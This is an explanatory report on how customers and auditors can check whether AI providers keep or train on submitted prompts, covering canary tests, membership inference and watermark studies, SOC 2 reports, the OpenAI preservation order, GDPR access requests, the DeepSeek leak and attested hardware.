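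The timing of a visit helps explain it. A visit within seconds could come from an automated safety check during processing, which a ZDR promise may allow. A visit on day 45 is harder to reconcile with a promise to delete content after 30 days, because someone must have kept the address until then. But the visitor might be a person who copied the address on day 2, or an outside company that received it from the provider, so the visit alone doesn't show that the original prompt was still stored.

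The planted content can also change which retention promise applies. An automated system might flag a prompt full of access keys as stolen data, and Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years even under ZDR. A harmless document with one link is therefore a better test of ordinary retention than a list of access keys.

If nobody opens the link or tries the key, the auditor learns almost nothing about storage. A provider can keep millions of prompts without anyone reading them, and any reviewers may have instructions not to click on links. Automated systems can also search stored text without an internet connection. No activity could mean that the provider deleted the prompts immediately, kept them for as long as it says it does, or archived them secretly.

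Planted credentials are more useful for finding misuse by intermediaries. Some customers buy access to models through a reseller, whose server decrypts each request and sends it on to the model's provider. The reseller therefore has the full text, whatever the provider promises. An auditor can send different credentials through each reseller and another set directly to the provider, then compare which ones people try to use.

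Suppose someone tries 6 of 20 keys sent through one reseller and none of 20 sent directly. If every key had the same chance of use and the events were independent, all six would fall in the reseller's group only about 1% of the time. But a thief who found one archive could try all six keys in a minute, and the auditor would then have seen one event, not six. It is better to spread the prompts over several weeks and accounts, and to count separate incidents rather than keys.

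Even a clear difference doesn't show who took the keys. It could have been an employee of the reseller, an intruder on its server, or another company the reseller uses. The model's provider also received the prompts sent through the reseller, so the auditor should send keys through several resellers that use the same provider. If people try only the keys sent through one reseller, the fault probably lies with that reseller or a company it works with.

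## Testing whether a provider trains on customers' data

Training on customers' text is easier to detect than storing it, because a later model may reveal something that the auditor sent only in prompts. If the auditor sent it through an account whose terms exclude training, that result would contradict the terms.

### Planting random numbers

The test uses canaries again. The difficulty is to know how a model would respond to one it had never seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) solve this in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* by having the data's owner choose the canary at random from a known set. Their example is a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. An auditor could adapt the idea to a hosted API as follows:

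1. Write 300 short business documents, each about an invented place or product, such as a replacement valve for a pumping station in "Velmarrow".
2. For each document, draw 1,000 random nine-digit part numbers. Pick one at random, insert it, and hold back the other 999.
3. Send the documents through an account whose terms exclude training, and keep all the numbers off the web.
4. Wait for the provider to release a model that it trained after receiving the documents.
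5. From a separate account, with web search and memory features switched off, ask the new model many times for each part number.
6. Score all 1,000 candidates by how closely the answers match them, for instance by the average number of opening digits in common, and find the rank of the number sent.

If the provider did not train on a document, nothing distinguishes the number sent from the 999 held back. It is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it scores above all the others is 1 in 1,000. More generally, if *x* is the canary sent and 𝒳 is the set of candidates, Zhang and colleagues prove that without training

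P(rank of *x* ≤ *k*) ≤ *k*/|𝒳|.

The proof is that, for any model, at most *k* candidates can have a rank of *k* or better, so a random choice lands on one of them with a probability of at most *k*/|𝒳|. The auditor doesn't need to know anything about the provider's training data or methods. Ties have to count against the auditor, because most candidates will match the answers equally badly. A number that ties for first with 400 others therefore ranks 401st.

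With 300 documents, a single first place is weak evidence, because the chance of getting at least one by accident is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. Three or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. If the model gives all nine digits of a number, that is much stronger evidence, because the chance of even one accidental match in 30,000 answers is about 3 in 100,000.

Scoring the candidates from the model's answers also keeps the held-back numbers secret. Some tests instead submit each candidate to the model and measure how predictable the text is to it. This gives the provider all 1,000 numbers, and it could train its next model on them, so the auditor would need a new held-back set for each model.

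The auditor may have to test several models. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers such as OpenAI acknowledge using some data from after a model's official cutoff date, so that date does not show which model could have learned the numbers. Testing more models also makes a high rank more likely to occur by chance, so the auditor has to correct for the number tested.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on a commercial provider's customer data. The evidence on how well it might work comes from experiments on models that researchers trained themselves and from attempts to find out whether commercial models were trained on particular public texts.

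### Why the held-back numbers matter

A model asked for a part number might answer "123-456-789" regardless of what data it was trained on. An auditor who had sent that number would see a perfect match and might accuse the provider of training on it. The rank test accounts for numbers that the model tends to produce anyway, because the random draw is no more likely to select one of them than any other candidate.

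Tests on existing text lack this protection. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given record was in a model's training data, and tried it on models trained through Google's and Amazon's services. Versions for language models usually check whether a text is unusually predictable to the model. To decide what counts as unusual, the tester needs comparable texts that the model was not trained on, and researchers have often used texts published after its training.

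The two groups then differ in date as well as in membership. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how much this matters. One common benchmark compares Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 with pages on events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published attack identified 43.2% of the older pages. A simple word-counting program that never consulted the model identified 94.7%, and searching the text for dates identified 52.3%. Methods that never consulted the model beat the best published result on all eight benchmarks examined.

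Narrowing the gap in dates between the two groups helps only partly. In one benchmark, the groups were scientific papers from February and March 2023, but the March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term tied to a conference deadline that month.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) ran a membership test on two sets of Wikipedia articles from different periods. The test separated them even though neither set had been in the training data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) likewise found that thresholds set with newer texts "end up testing for temporal shift rather than membership".

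A law firm would make the same mistake if it compared memos it sent to an API last year with memos it wrote this year. A new model might predict last year's memos better because its training data included news about the same cases.

Even a randomly chosen detail can produce a false positive if other people write about it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list containing "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of her books would still favour "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews and fan pages. This is less of a problem for private prompts, as long as nobody publishes the invented details.

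When researchers control which texts a model sees, ordinary text gives only a weak signal that the model trained on it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models on random selections of web pages to calibrate one of the strongest known attacks (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For models that saw each text once, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699, depending on the model's size. In a separate comparison, training a model on half as many texts, but showing it each one twice, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. An outsider could not run this attack on a commercial model, because it requires training many similar models.

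### Letting the auditor begin the reply

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) describe a less demanding method in *Uncovering the Tells*. It tests whether a whole collection of documents was in the training data and needs only the model's text output.

The auditor asks the model to predict tokens in a document twice, once from the preceding text alone and once with extracts from three similar documents placed before that text. The extracts often improve the predictions if the document is new to the model, but tend to worsen them if the model has memorised it. The contamination score is the share of changed predictions that got worse. For one patent text that a model had trained on, the extracts corrected two predictions and worsened 11, giving a score of 11/13, or 0.85. For a patent text from 2025, they corrected ten and worsened one, giving a score of 0.09.

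The extracts change only about one prediction in ten, so checking every token would waste most of the requests. Lau and colleagues check 16 positions per document, chosen from wording the document shares with the extracts. With two requests per position and 100 documents, a test takes at most 3,200 requests.

On 11 open models whose training data are public, the method distinguished collections used in training from those that were not, with an average AUC of 0.952. Three other methods that use only the model's text scored between 0.562 and 0.732. For single documents, the new method's AUC was about 0.74. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the collections not used in training were newer than the training data, so the difference in dates may have contributed to these results. They argue that a difference in subject matter alone would not easily explain why relevant extracts make predictions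 worse. Their argument is reasonable, but a test with data randomly held back from training would be better evidence.

The method depends on assistant prefill, an API feature that lets the customer write the beginning of the model's reply. Without it, a chat model tends to comment on a document instead of continuing it. Prefill worked well on open models but not on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. When Lau and colleagues gave these two models a document without extracts, 93% of the replies still sounded like an assistant, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. They call the audit of both models unreliable.

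Results for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 were inconclusive because collections the researchers expected to be in the training data scored close to material from 2026. Testing all five models cost no more than $133.

Some providers have already withdrawn prefill for newer models. The test also becomes weaker as models improve, because training on the extracts has little effect on a model that already predicts most ordinary text correctly. Random part numbers avoid this second problem, since even a very capable model can't predict one it hasn't seen.

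### Watermarks in customers' data

A canary consists of a few unusual strings, while a data watermark is a faint statistical pattern spread across many records. The watermark can therefore remain detectable even if the model memorises none of those records.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) developed a watermark based on pairs of words. They drew 250 random pairs from the common words in a set of 1,000 exam questions and kept the list secret. They had GPT-5 lightly edit the questions so that the two words of a pair appeared in the same question more often. To test a model, they asked it for 20,000 new exam questions and checked whether the secret pairs occurred together more often than other pairs.

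The statistics resemble those of the rank test because the randomness again comes from the auditor's choice. Suppose that 1% of all possible pairs occur together noticeably more often in the model's output than in the original data. Without training, about 2.5 of the 250 secret pairs should do so by chance, and the probability that ten or more do is about 1 in 4,000. Huang and colleagues prove that this limit on the probability of a false accusation holds for any model and any training procedure.

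They fine-tuned four small open models on three sets of questions and detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% level. TRACE, an earlier watermark that also needs only generated text for detection, succeeded in 36. The new watermark was harder to detect when they mixed the questions with other text. They still detected it in all four models when watermarked text made up 3.3% of the total, but in only three at 1.6% and only the two larger ones at 0.7%.

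One customer's prompts would probably make up far less than 0.7% of a large provider's training data. The study also tested only fine-tuning, with three passes over the data, and the auditor asked the model for the same kind of text that carried the watermark. The method therefore suits a large customer who suspects that a provider fine-tuned a model on a small, specialised dataset. Like canaries, it can't test unmarked prompts the customer has already sent.

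*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) instead hides two-part sequences of invisible characters in documents. The auditor later puts the first part of a sequence in a prompt and checks whether the model produces the second. The watermark leaves the visible text unchanged, but a provider that strips unusual characters during routine cleaning would remove it.

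### Training on customers' ratings

Providers also improve models through reinforcement learning, scoring a model's replies and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that score well. This changes the model's style more than its store of facts, so the model may not learn a planted number at all. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tested this with random strings in documents and reported an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing.

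In their alternative, the auditor puts a rare marker in some documents, asks for a distinctive pattern in the reply, such as a short series of emojis, and rates the reply more highly if it contains the pattern. If the provider trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce the pattern whenever the marker appears.

For each of two tasks, Chen and colleagues trained 100 small models, half with the documents and half without. On the question-answering task, the test identified 67% of the models trained with the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. The planted examples made up 1% of the training data after any filtering, and the signal collapsed when their share fell below 0.1%. If a provider's dataset were similar in size to published reinforcement learning datasets of about 31,000 and 144,000 examples, reaching 1% would require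 roughly 300 to 1,400 planted examples to survive filtering, which a determined auditor might manage.

A positive result would still be modest evidence. The paper reports that if half of all providers broke their promise, 87% of accusations would be correct. If only one in 20 did, about 26% would be correct at the same error rates. Chen and colleagues also set their threshold using models that they knew had not trained on the documents. An outside auditor doesn't have such models, but could instead draw the marker at random from 1,000 candidates and use the rank test.

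Ratings also raise a contractual problem. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) points out that giving feedback can override a user's choice to opt out of training, so an auditor who rates replies may be permitting the use that the test is meant to detect. In the simpler test with part numbers, the auditor should never click a rating button.

### What the tests need from an API

Many membership tests need the model's probability for each token of a text. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's and Google's APIs can return token probabilities, although this varies by model and might change. Huang and colleagues note that Claude's API does not provide them. Probabilities for only the tokens a model generates aren't always enough, because the auditor may need the probability of a token the model did not generate.

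*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) uses the provider's fine-tuning service, so it doesn't need the model's output probabilities. The auditor fine-tunes the model on the disputed text and, separately, on text the model has certainly never seen, then compares how each changes the model's output. The auditor has to give the provider the disputed text again, and the provider can limit what customers may adjust.

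| Test | What the auditor needs | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, scored from the model's answers | Generated text | Any text API |
| Random numbers, scored by probability | Probabilities for tokens the auditor chooses | Some providers and models |
| Contamination score of Lau and colleagues | Assistant prefill | Some providers have withdrawn it for newer models |
| Word-pair watermark of Huang and colleagues | Thousands of generated texts | Any text API |
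| Planted habit of Chen and colleagues | Token probabilities and a way to rate replies | Some providers and models |
| *Hey, That's My Data!* | Fine-tuning and text the model has never seen | Providers that sell fine-tuning |

### What a clean result can establish

Suppose the auditor sends *n* canaries and the later model shows no sign of any of them. Let *p* be the share of customers' records that the provider uses for training, and *s* the probability that the test detects a canary if the provider uses it. Each canary then has a probability *ps* of giving the provider away. If the canaries are independent, the probability that all *n* come back clean is

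(1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

The largest *p* that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. For small *ps*, the expression is close to e^(−*nps*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so

*p* ≤ 3/(*ns*), approximately.

| Chance of detecting a used canary (*s*) | Limit on *p* from 300 clean canaries | Clean canaries needed to limit *p* to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 3,000 |
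| 0.03 | 33% | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100%, so no limit at all | 30,000 |

The auditor chooses *n* but usually doesn't know *s*. The auditor can estimate *s* by sending a second set of canaries, as a control, through an account whose terms allow training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it examined use consumers' chats for training, in some cases unless the user opts out. If the later model has learned 30 of 300 canaries sent through a consumer account, *s* is probably around 10% or higher, since the provider may not have used all 300. This estimate assumes the provider would process business data in the same way. If the model has learned none of the control canaries either, the auditor has no evidence that the test can detect training, so a clean result from the business account is very weak evidence that the provider doesn't train on business data.

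Canaries from one account are not independent, because a provider is likely to include or exclude whole accounts, for example when an engineer sets one account's training flag wrongly. If an auditor sends all 300 canaries through one account, they mostly test whether the provider used that account. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and the provider uses either all of an account's records or none. Then 300 clean canaries from one account leave it plausible that the provider trains on up to 95% of accounts. Putting ten canaries in each of 30 accounts lowers that limit to about 15%, and putting one in each of 300 accounts lowers it to 10%.

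The accounts also have to resemble those of ordinary customers. A provider may select data by language, industry or volume, and thirty new accounts that send only short memos about pumping stations might never be selected. The rank test does not have this weakness because it relies only on the random choice of numbers, so a strong positive result from one account is strong evidence that the provider trained on that account's data.

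### Why detection may be close to zero

Several ordinary steps in preparing training data can remove a canary or its effect. For example, quality filters may discard random strings as junk. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) therefore uses canaries written by a language model set to make less predictable word choices. These canaries are close enough to ordinary text for a model to learn easily, but unusual enough to recognise. The best balance between the two depended on how much of the model the training could change, which an outsider doesn't know.

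Repeating a canary makes a model more likely to memorise it, but deduplication, which removes repeated text, may cut a hundred copies to one. Varying the wording around the canary's number might help if the provider removes only near-identical documents. Otherwise the model may see the canary only once, and Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that a single exposure often leaves little trace.

The provider might also rewrite the data before training on it. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) found that this undermines existing detectors, because they look for the original wording. The paper tries to detect the training anyway by using another model to search for rewrites that resemble what the suspect model was trained on. A part number in the original data might survive a paraphrase but would probably be lost in a summary.

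A provider could also use customers' text to train a system that never produces text for them, such as a safety classifier that only returns a label or score. Providers can publish summaries of groups of conversations, as Anthropic did with Claude conversations in August 2026, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026). The paper argues that attackers could extract private information from a system that produces such summaries by planting conversations in it. Publishing summaries isn't training, but if a provider trained a model on them, the model would be unlikely to learn a number that appeared in one conversation. A provider that wanted to hide training could also alter the model's outputs to suppress traces of it.

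*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a test meant to show directly that a model was not trained on a set of documents. Two models that weren't trained on the documents tend to rank them similarly by how hard they are to predict, and training one of the models on them makes the rankings less similar. The auditor compares the suspect model's ranking with those of a reference model that wasn't trained on the documents and a copy of it that was. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to that of the original reference model, the test classifies the suspect model as not trained on the documents.

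In the main experiment, the test correctly cleared four models on all eight datasets and never cleared a fifth model that had trained on them. But the result depended on the reference model. With either of two smaller reference models, the test wrongly cleared the fifth model on three of the four datasets that Shetty and colleagues tried. The test also needs token probabilities across the model's whole vocabulary, and it assumes that the provider used either all of the documents or none, which would not hold if the provider trained on a small share of a customer's prompts.

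## Evidence from inside the provider: audit reports, legal process and leaks

A provider can pass every outside test while copying prompts to a disk nobody reads. A customer can learn about such a copy only from someone who has looked inside the provider's systems or from records the provider disclosed, willingly or not. Such evidence is usually better for showing that a provider kept data than that it deleted it.

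| Evidence | Who produces it | As evidence that data was kept | As evidence that data was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An accountant whom the provider pays | Moderate, if the report lists failures | Moderate, if the accountant tested deletion |
| Reply to a data access request | The provider | Strong, because it is an admission | Weak |
| Court orders and disclosure | The provider, under compulsion | Strong | Weak, unless someone inspects the systems |
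| Exposed database | Whoever finds it | Strong, if the records are authentic | None |
| Regulator's investigation | An official who can demand documents | Strong | Moderate, for the systems examined |

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Companies that buy cloud services often ask the vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls. A control is a procedure or technical measure, such as a program that erases old logs every night. The accountant judges the controls against the *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

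A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether they worked over a period, and describes the accountant's tests and results. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers only security and assesses the design of one platform's controls on a single day, 1 August 2025. A report of this kind contains no evidence about how long any data was stored.

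In a SOC 2 examination, the vendor's management describes the system, writes the controls and asserts that they meet the criteria. The criteria are general. The one closest to deleting users' prompts requires that a company "disposes of confidential information to meet the entity's objectives", and those objectives come from the vendor's own commitments to its customers. A provider that promises deletion after 30 days and one that promises it after two years could both meet this criterion.

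Suppose a provider writes this control: "A scheduled job erases API logs older than 30 days." The accountant might read the job's settings and then check a sample of days to see whether it ran. With 25 random checks, the accountant would have a 28% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of runs, and a 78% chance of missing one that affects 1%. The sample also covers only that job's runs. If an engineer had copied a week of logs to another server to investigate a bug, the job could still run perfectly every night, and the sample would not include the copy.

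Many SOC 2 reports don't test deletion. The vendor can choose to have only security examined, and the criteria on disposal belong to two optional categories, confidentiality and privacy. Privacy covers only personal information, so it wouldn't cover a prompt containing only source code. One privacy criterion limits the use of personal information to the purposes the company has identified, which is the closest any of the criteria come to a promise not to train on customers' data. Iterative's *A Type 2 Independent Service Auditor’s Report on Controls*, one of the few such reports that anyone can download, covers security, confidentiality and availability but not privacy.

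Even within a category, the accountant has some discretion over what to assess. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a revision added guidance against keeping confidential data longer than its purpose requires. But the AICPA calls such guidance "points of focus" and does not require an accountant to assess whether a company has addressed each one.

An audit report may not cover zero data retention (ZDR). AICPA distinguishes commitments made to all customers from those made to meet individual customers' needs, and ZDR is often an individual commitment. A customer with ZDR should check whether the system description mentions it, because a clean opinion on the default 30-day deletion is little evidence of how the provider handles ZDR requests, which take a separate path.

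OpenAI's reports have a fairly wide scope. Its *Trust Portal* lists Type 2 reports for January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026, both covering security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. According to *Product compliance status* (2026), the reports cover the API, the coding tool Codex and the business and education versions of ChatGPT, but not the consumer Free, Plus and Pro plans.

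A customer may also need reports from several companies. Salesforce, for example, has agreements that require outside model providers to erase prompts after replying. But Shrivastava and Gupta describe an audit trail in which Salesforce itself can record the original prompt, a version with sensitive details masked, and the model's output. A report on the model provider would not cover those records.

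Finally, an accountant can test only what has left a record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that companies often scatter the relevant records across tools and emails or never create them. The paper proposes a ledger that programs can add to but not alter without detection, listing which data went into each model and who approved it. If a provider kept one, an accountant could look for customers' prompts among the approved training sets. The ledger would still omit any copying that the provider's software did not record in it.

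### Doubts about automated reports

Dozens of companies now sell software that gathers evidence for SOC 2 examinations, and some promise a report within weeks or even hours. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) quotes accountants who worry that these promises push audit firms to cut corners. One described reports that differ only in the client's logo. Another concern is that a rushed accountant may just question the client and accept the answers. For a deletion promise, that would add almost nothing to the provider's own documentation.

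The accountants quoted have an interest here because their firms compete with cheaper ones, and the Journal is the AICPA's own magazine. But a much more serious accusation followed in March, against a startup called Delve. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous account by someone at one of the startup's clients, alleges that the startup wrote auditors' conclusions before any audit took place. It also alleges that the software offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and published a page of security measures for each client before the client had done any work. The author relies partly on a leaked spreadsheet of reports, and estimates that over 99% of the startup's clients in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms.

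Delve's founders denied wrongdoing. They said a malicious actor had bought access to the service and taken company data, and they offered customers free new audits, according to Particle News' *Y Combinator drops Delve after allegations*. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the allegations are true, the companies that relied on the reports may bear much of the legal risk.

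One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, whose gateway handles prompts as it passes requests from a company's programs to various AI models. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces a new report, prepared with a different software vendor and an independent auditor. Repeating the work shows that the earlier report had lost its value as evidence, but it doesn't show that LiteLLM's earlier controls were bad.

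The AICPA responded by tightening peer review, in which accountants inspect each other's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers often need to read more than one file. If a firm seems risky, they may compare about five of its examinations, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If these matches show that the firm did not respond to each client's risks, the work does not meet professional standards.

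A customer who receives a single report can't make that comparison, though a large company could compare reports from several vendors that used the same audit firm. A customer can also look for the deletion control in a report and read how the accountant tested it. If the only test was "inquired of management", the report is weak evidence that the provider deletes prompts. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* also raises the issue of independence, namely whether a contract with the software vendor restricts the auditor's power to set the scope, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

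### The preservation order against OpenAI

A provider can also change what it keeps without changing its software or its published terms. OpenAI did this in 2025 as part of a copyright case that The New York Times filed in late 2023.

In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the purpose was to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that the court refused to narrow the order days later. The district judge, Sidney Stein, then rejected OpenAI's objections and noted that the company's user agreement allowed retention in legal proceedings.

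OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out who was affected.

| Service | OpenAI's usual rule | During the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | Kept them |
| API without ZDR | Removes prompts and replies from its logs after 30 days | Kept them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | No change |
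| API with ZDR | Never logs prompts or replies | Had nothing to keep |

The two exemptions had different grounds. The court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, so those customers depended on a judge's decision. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with ZDR because the company had never stored their text. An order to preserve logs can't cover a prompt that no longer exists, which gives ZDR a practical advantage over a short retention period. Willison expected some paying API customers to move to providers whose retention policies the order did not affect.

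OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, as the court confirmed in an order of 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep most of what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving output from certain agreed accounts. On 22 October, OpenAI described the remaining store as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data", which only a small legal and security team could open. The store probably includes data from before the preservation order because a chat that a user deleted in late April could still have been in its 30-day deletion period when the order arrived.

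The plaintiffs did obtain an order for other chat logs. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. OpenAI had drawn the sample from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, before the preservation order existed. Those logs were available because ChatGPT ordinarily saves a user's chats until the user deletes them.

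An API customer who tested OpenAI's service every day that summer could not have detected the change through those tests. OpenAI put the preserved text in a separate system, so the API could return the same answers at the same speed, and a request for a deleted object could still fail. Customers learned of the change from court filings, the press and OpenAI's announcement of 5 June. The change did not breach the published 30-day limit, which has an exception for legal requirements.

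It might not have appeared as a failure in an accountant's report either. The order was in force for about a quarter of each of OpenAI's two SOC 2 periods. Because OpenAI's commitments include the legal exception, an accountant could properly have found that the deletion controls met those commitments in both periods, even while OpenAI was keeping text that many customers believed it had erased.

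### Asking the provider for its file

A European consumer can look for such a copy under Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them and ask how long it plans to keep the data. The company normally has a month to answer, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

The request can serve as a test if the auditor knows what the file ought to contain. A person with a consumer account could proceed as follows:

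1. Send 60 prompts, each with its own canary inside a sentence about the sender, such as a made-up membership number.
2. Leave 20 of them in the account. Delete 20 more 45 days before making the request, and the last 20 five days before.
3. Ask for all prompts and replies, including deleted ones, as well as safety logs, labels derived from the text, and copies held for legal reasons.
4. Search the reply for all 60 canaries.

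The 20 prompts still in the account are a control. If they are missing from the reply, the provider's search was incomplete, and the absence of the deleted prompts is not evidence that they were erased. The prompts deleted five days earlier are a second control. If the provider takes up to 30 days to erase deleted chats, some of these prompts should still exist, and finding them in the reply would show that the search covers text the user can no longer see.

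| What the reply contains | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the prompts left in the account | The provider erased the others, or did not search where it keeps deleted text |
| Those and the prompts deleted five days earlier | The result fits a 30-day limit |
| Any prompt deleted 45 days earlier | The provider kept it beyond 30 days, so it must rely on an exception or has broken its promise |
| None of the 60 | The search failed, so the test shows nothing about deletion |

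The second result is the best a provider can get, and it still shows only what the provider admits to holding. Staff usually search by account, so they would miss a copy from which the provider has removed the account number, perhaps for use in training. The GDPR also does not require a company to provide access if it can show that it cannot identify the person. If the provider gathers the data three weeks after receiving the request, its normal deletion process may already have removed some of it, so the auditor should ask for the date of the search.

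The right belongs to individuals, so a business customer can't use it to obtain its own prompts. When a business sends customers' data through an API, the provider usually acts on the business's behalf, so a person whose data is in a prompt has to ask the business first. The business can pass the request on, but its contract with the provider determines how much help it gets.

In the Echo study, such requests at least got Amazon to reveal some of the interests it had inferred. A request to OpenAI produced less. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI did not answer his access request adequately. The request concerned what the model had learned about him from other sources, which is much harder to retrieve than a prompt stored under an account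 number, so the result is a poor guide to how the test above would turn out.

### Chats in an exposed database

Leaks don't depend on the provider's cooperation. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs going back to 6 January, including chat history in plain text, secret keys and details of internal systems. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it.

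The discovery showed that DeepSeek had written those chats in readable form to a log, in a system separate from the model, which no timing test could have shown. If the company had promised not to log prompts, a single authentic log entry would have shown that it broke the promise.

DeepSeek had made no such promise. Its privacy policy at the time allowed it to collect and store users' chats, so the database was evidence of a security failure, not of a breached retention limit. A leak can show that a provider kept data too long only if it contains dates and the auditor knows which terms applied to the account. For example, a log line from 6 January would be consistent with a 30-day limit if it were found at the end of that month, but not if it were found in June, unless an exception applied.

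An auditor can infer very little about a provider's data retention from the absence of leaks, because a careful provider may store everything for years without exposing any of it. A careless provider may leak data even if it keeps it for only a day. Leaks therefore come disproportionately from companies with weak security, so auditors can't use them to estimate how often providers in general break deletion promises. The auditor also has to establish that leaked records are real. A customer who found their own canary in the logs would have good evidence of this, but reading or downloading other people's chats to look for it could be unlawful.

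### What regulators can demand

A regulator can ask for records that outsiders can't see. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and a false statement about data handling may count as deception. In January 2024, FTC staff published a warning that companies selling access to AI models could be liable for breaking their privacy commitments, including promises not to secretly use customers' data to train or update models. The warning covered promises in both advertising and terms of service.

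The FTC had already brought cases about deletion. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo app that had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company had kept them indefinitely, and the settlement required it to delete the photos and the face recognition models built from users' photos. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over children's use of Alexa. One allegation was that Amazon failed to remove transcripts of children's speech from all its databases after parents asked for deletion. An outside test might well have missed this, because a parent could find the recording gone while the transcript remained.

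These cases are better evidence about deletion than most SOC 2 reports, since an investigator can ask where each copy went. A similar investigation could establish whether xAI erased the repositories that Grok Build had uploaded, which no customer could confirm. But both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations, and such investigations often finish years after the events.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. Most of the questions were about the safety of children and teenagers, but one was about how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. The answers go to the FTC, so customers benefit only if the agency publishes its findings or opens a case.

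European data protection authorities have broader formal powers. Under the GDPR they can require information, enter premises, access the equipment that processes the data, and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. They have sometimes needed only a screenshot in cookie consent cases, but a dispute over prompt deletion would require these investigative powers.

Those powers work best against a company that accepts the regulator's authority. In January 2025 Italy's regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, what it used the data for, and whether it stored the data in China. The companies behind DeepSeek replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, the day after Wiz published its findings, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then, the exposed database had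 revealed more about DeepSeek's logs than the company's answers to the regulator had.

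## Making the server checkable: attested hardware and cryptographic proofs

Leaks, court orders and regulators usually reveal how a provider handled data only after customers have sent it. A provider can instead let customers check beforehand which code will receive their prompts. A browser automatically gives an auditor the code it runs. For a server, the closest equivalent is remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the code the server is running.

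Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives two examples of how an ordinary cloud service could log data it had promised not to log, without outsiders noticing. An update could accidentally add logging, or a server that decrypts traffic could record thousands of requests while engineers fix a fault.

### How a phone checks a server

Remote attestation relies on an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a part of a computer whose memory the processor shields from everything else on the machine. Even an administrator who controls the rest of the machine shouldn't be able to read the data inside.

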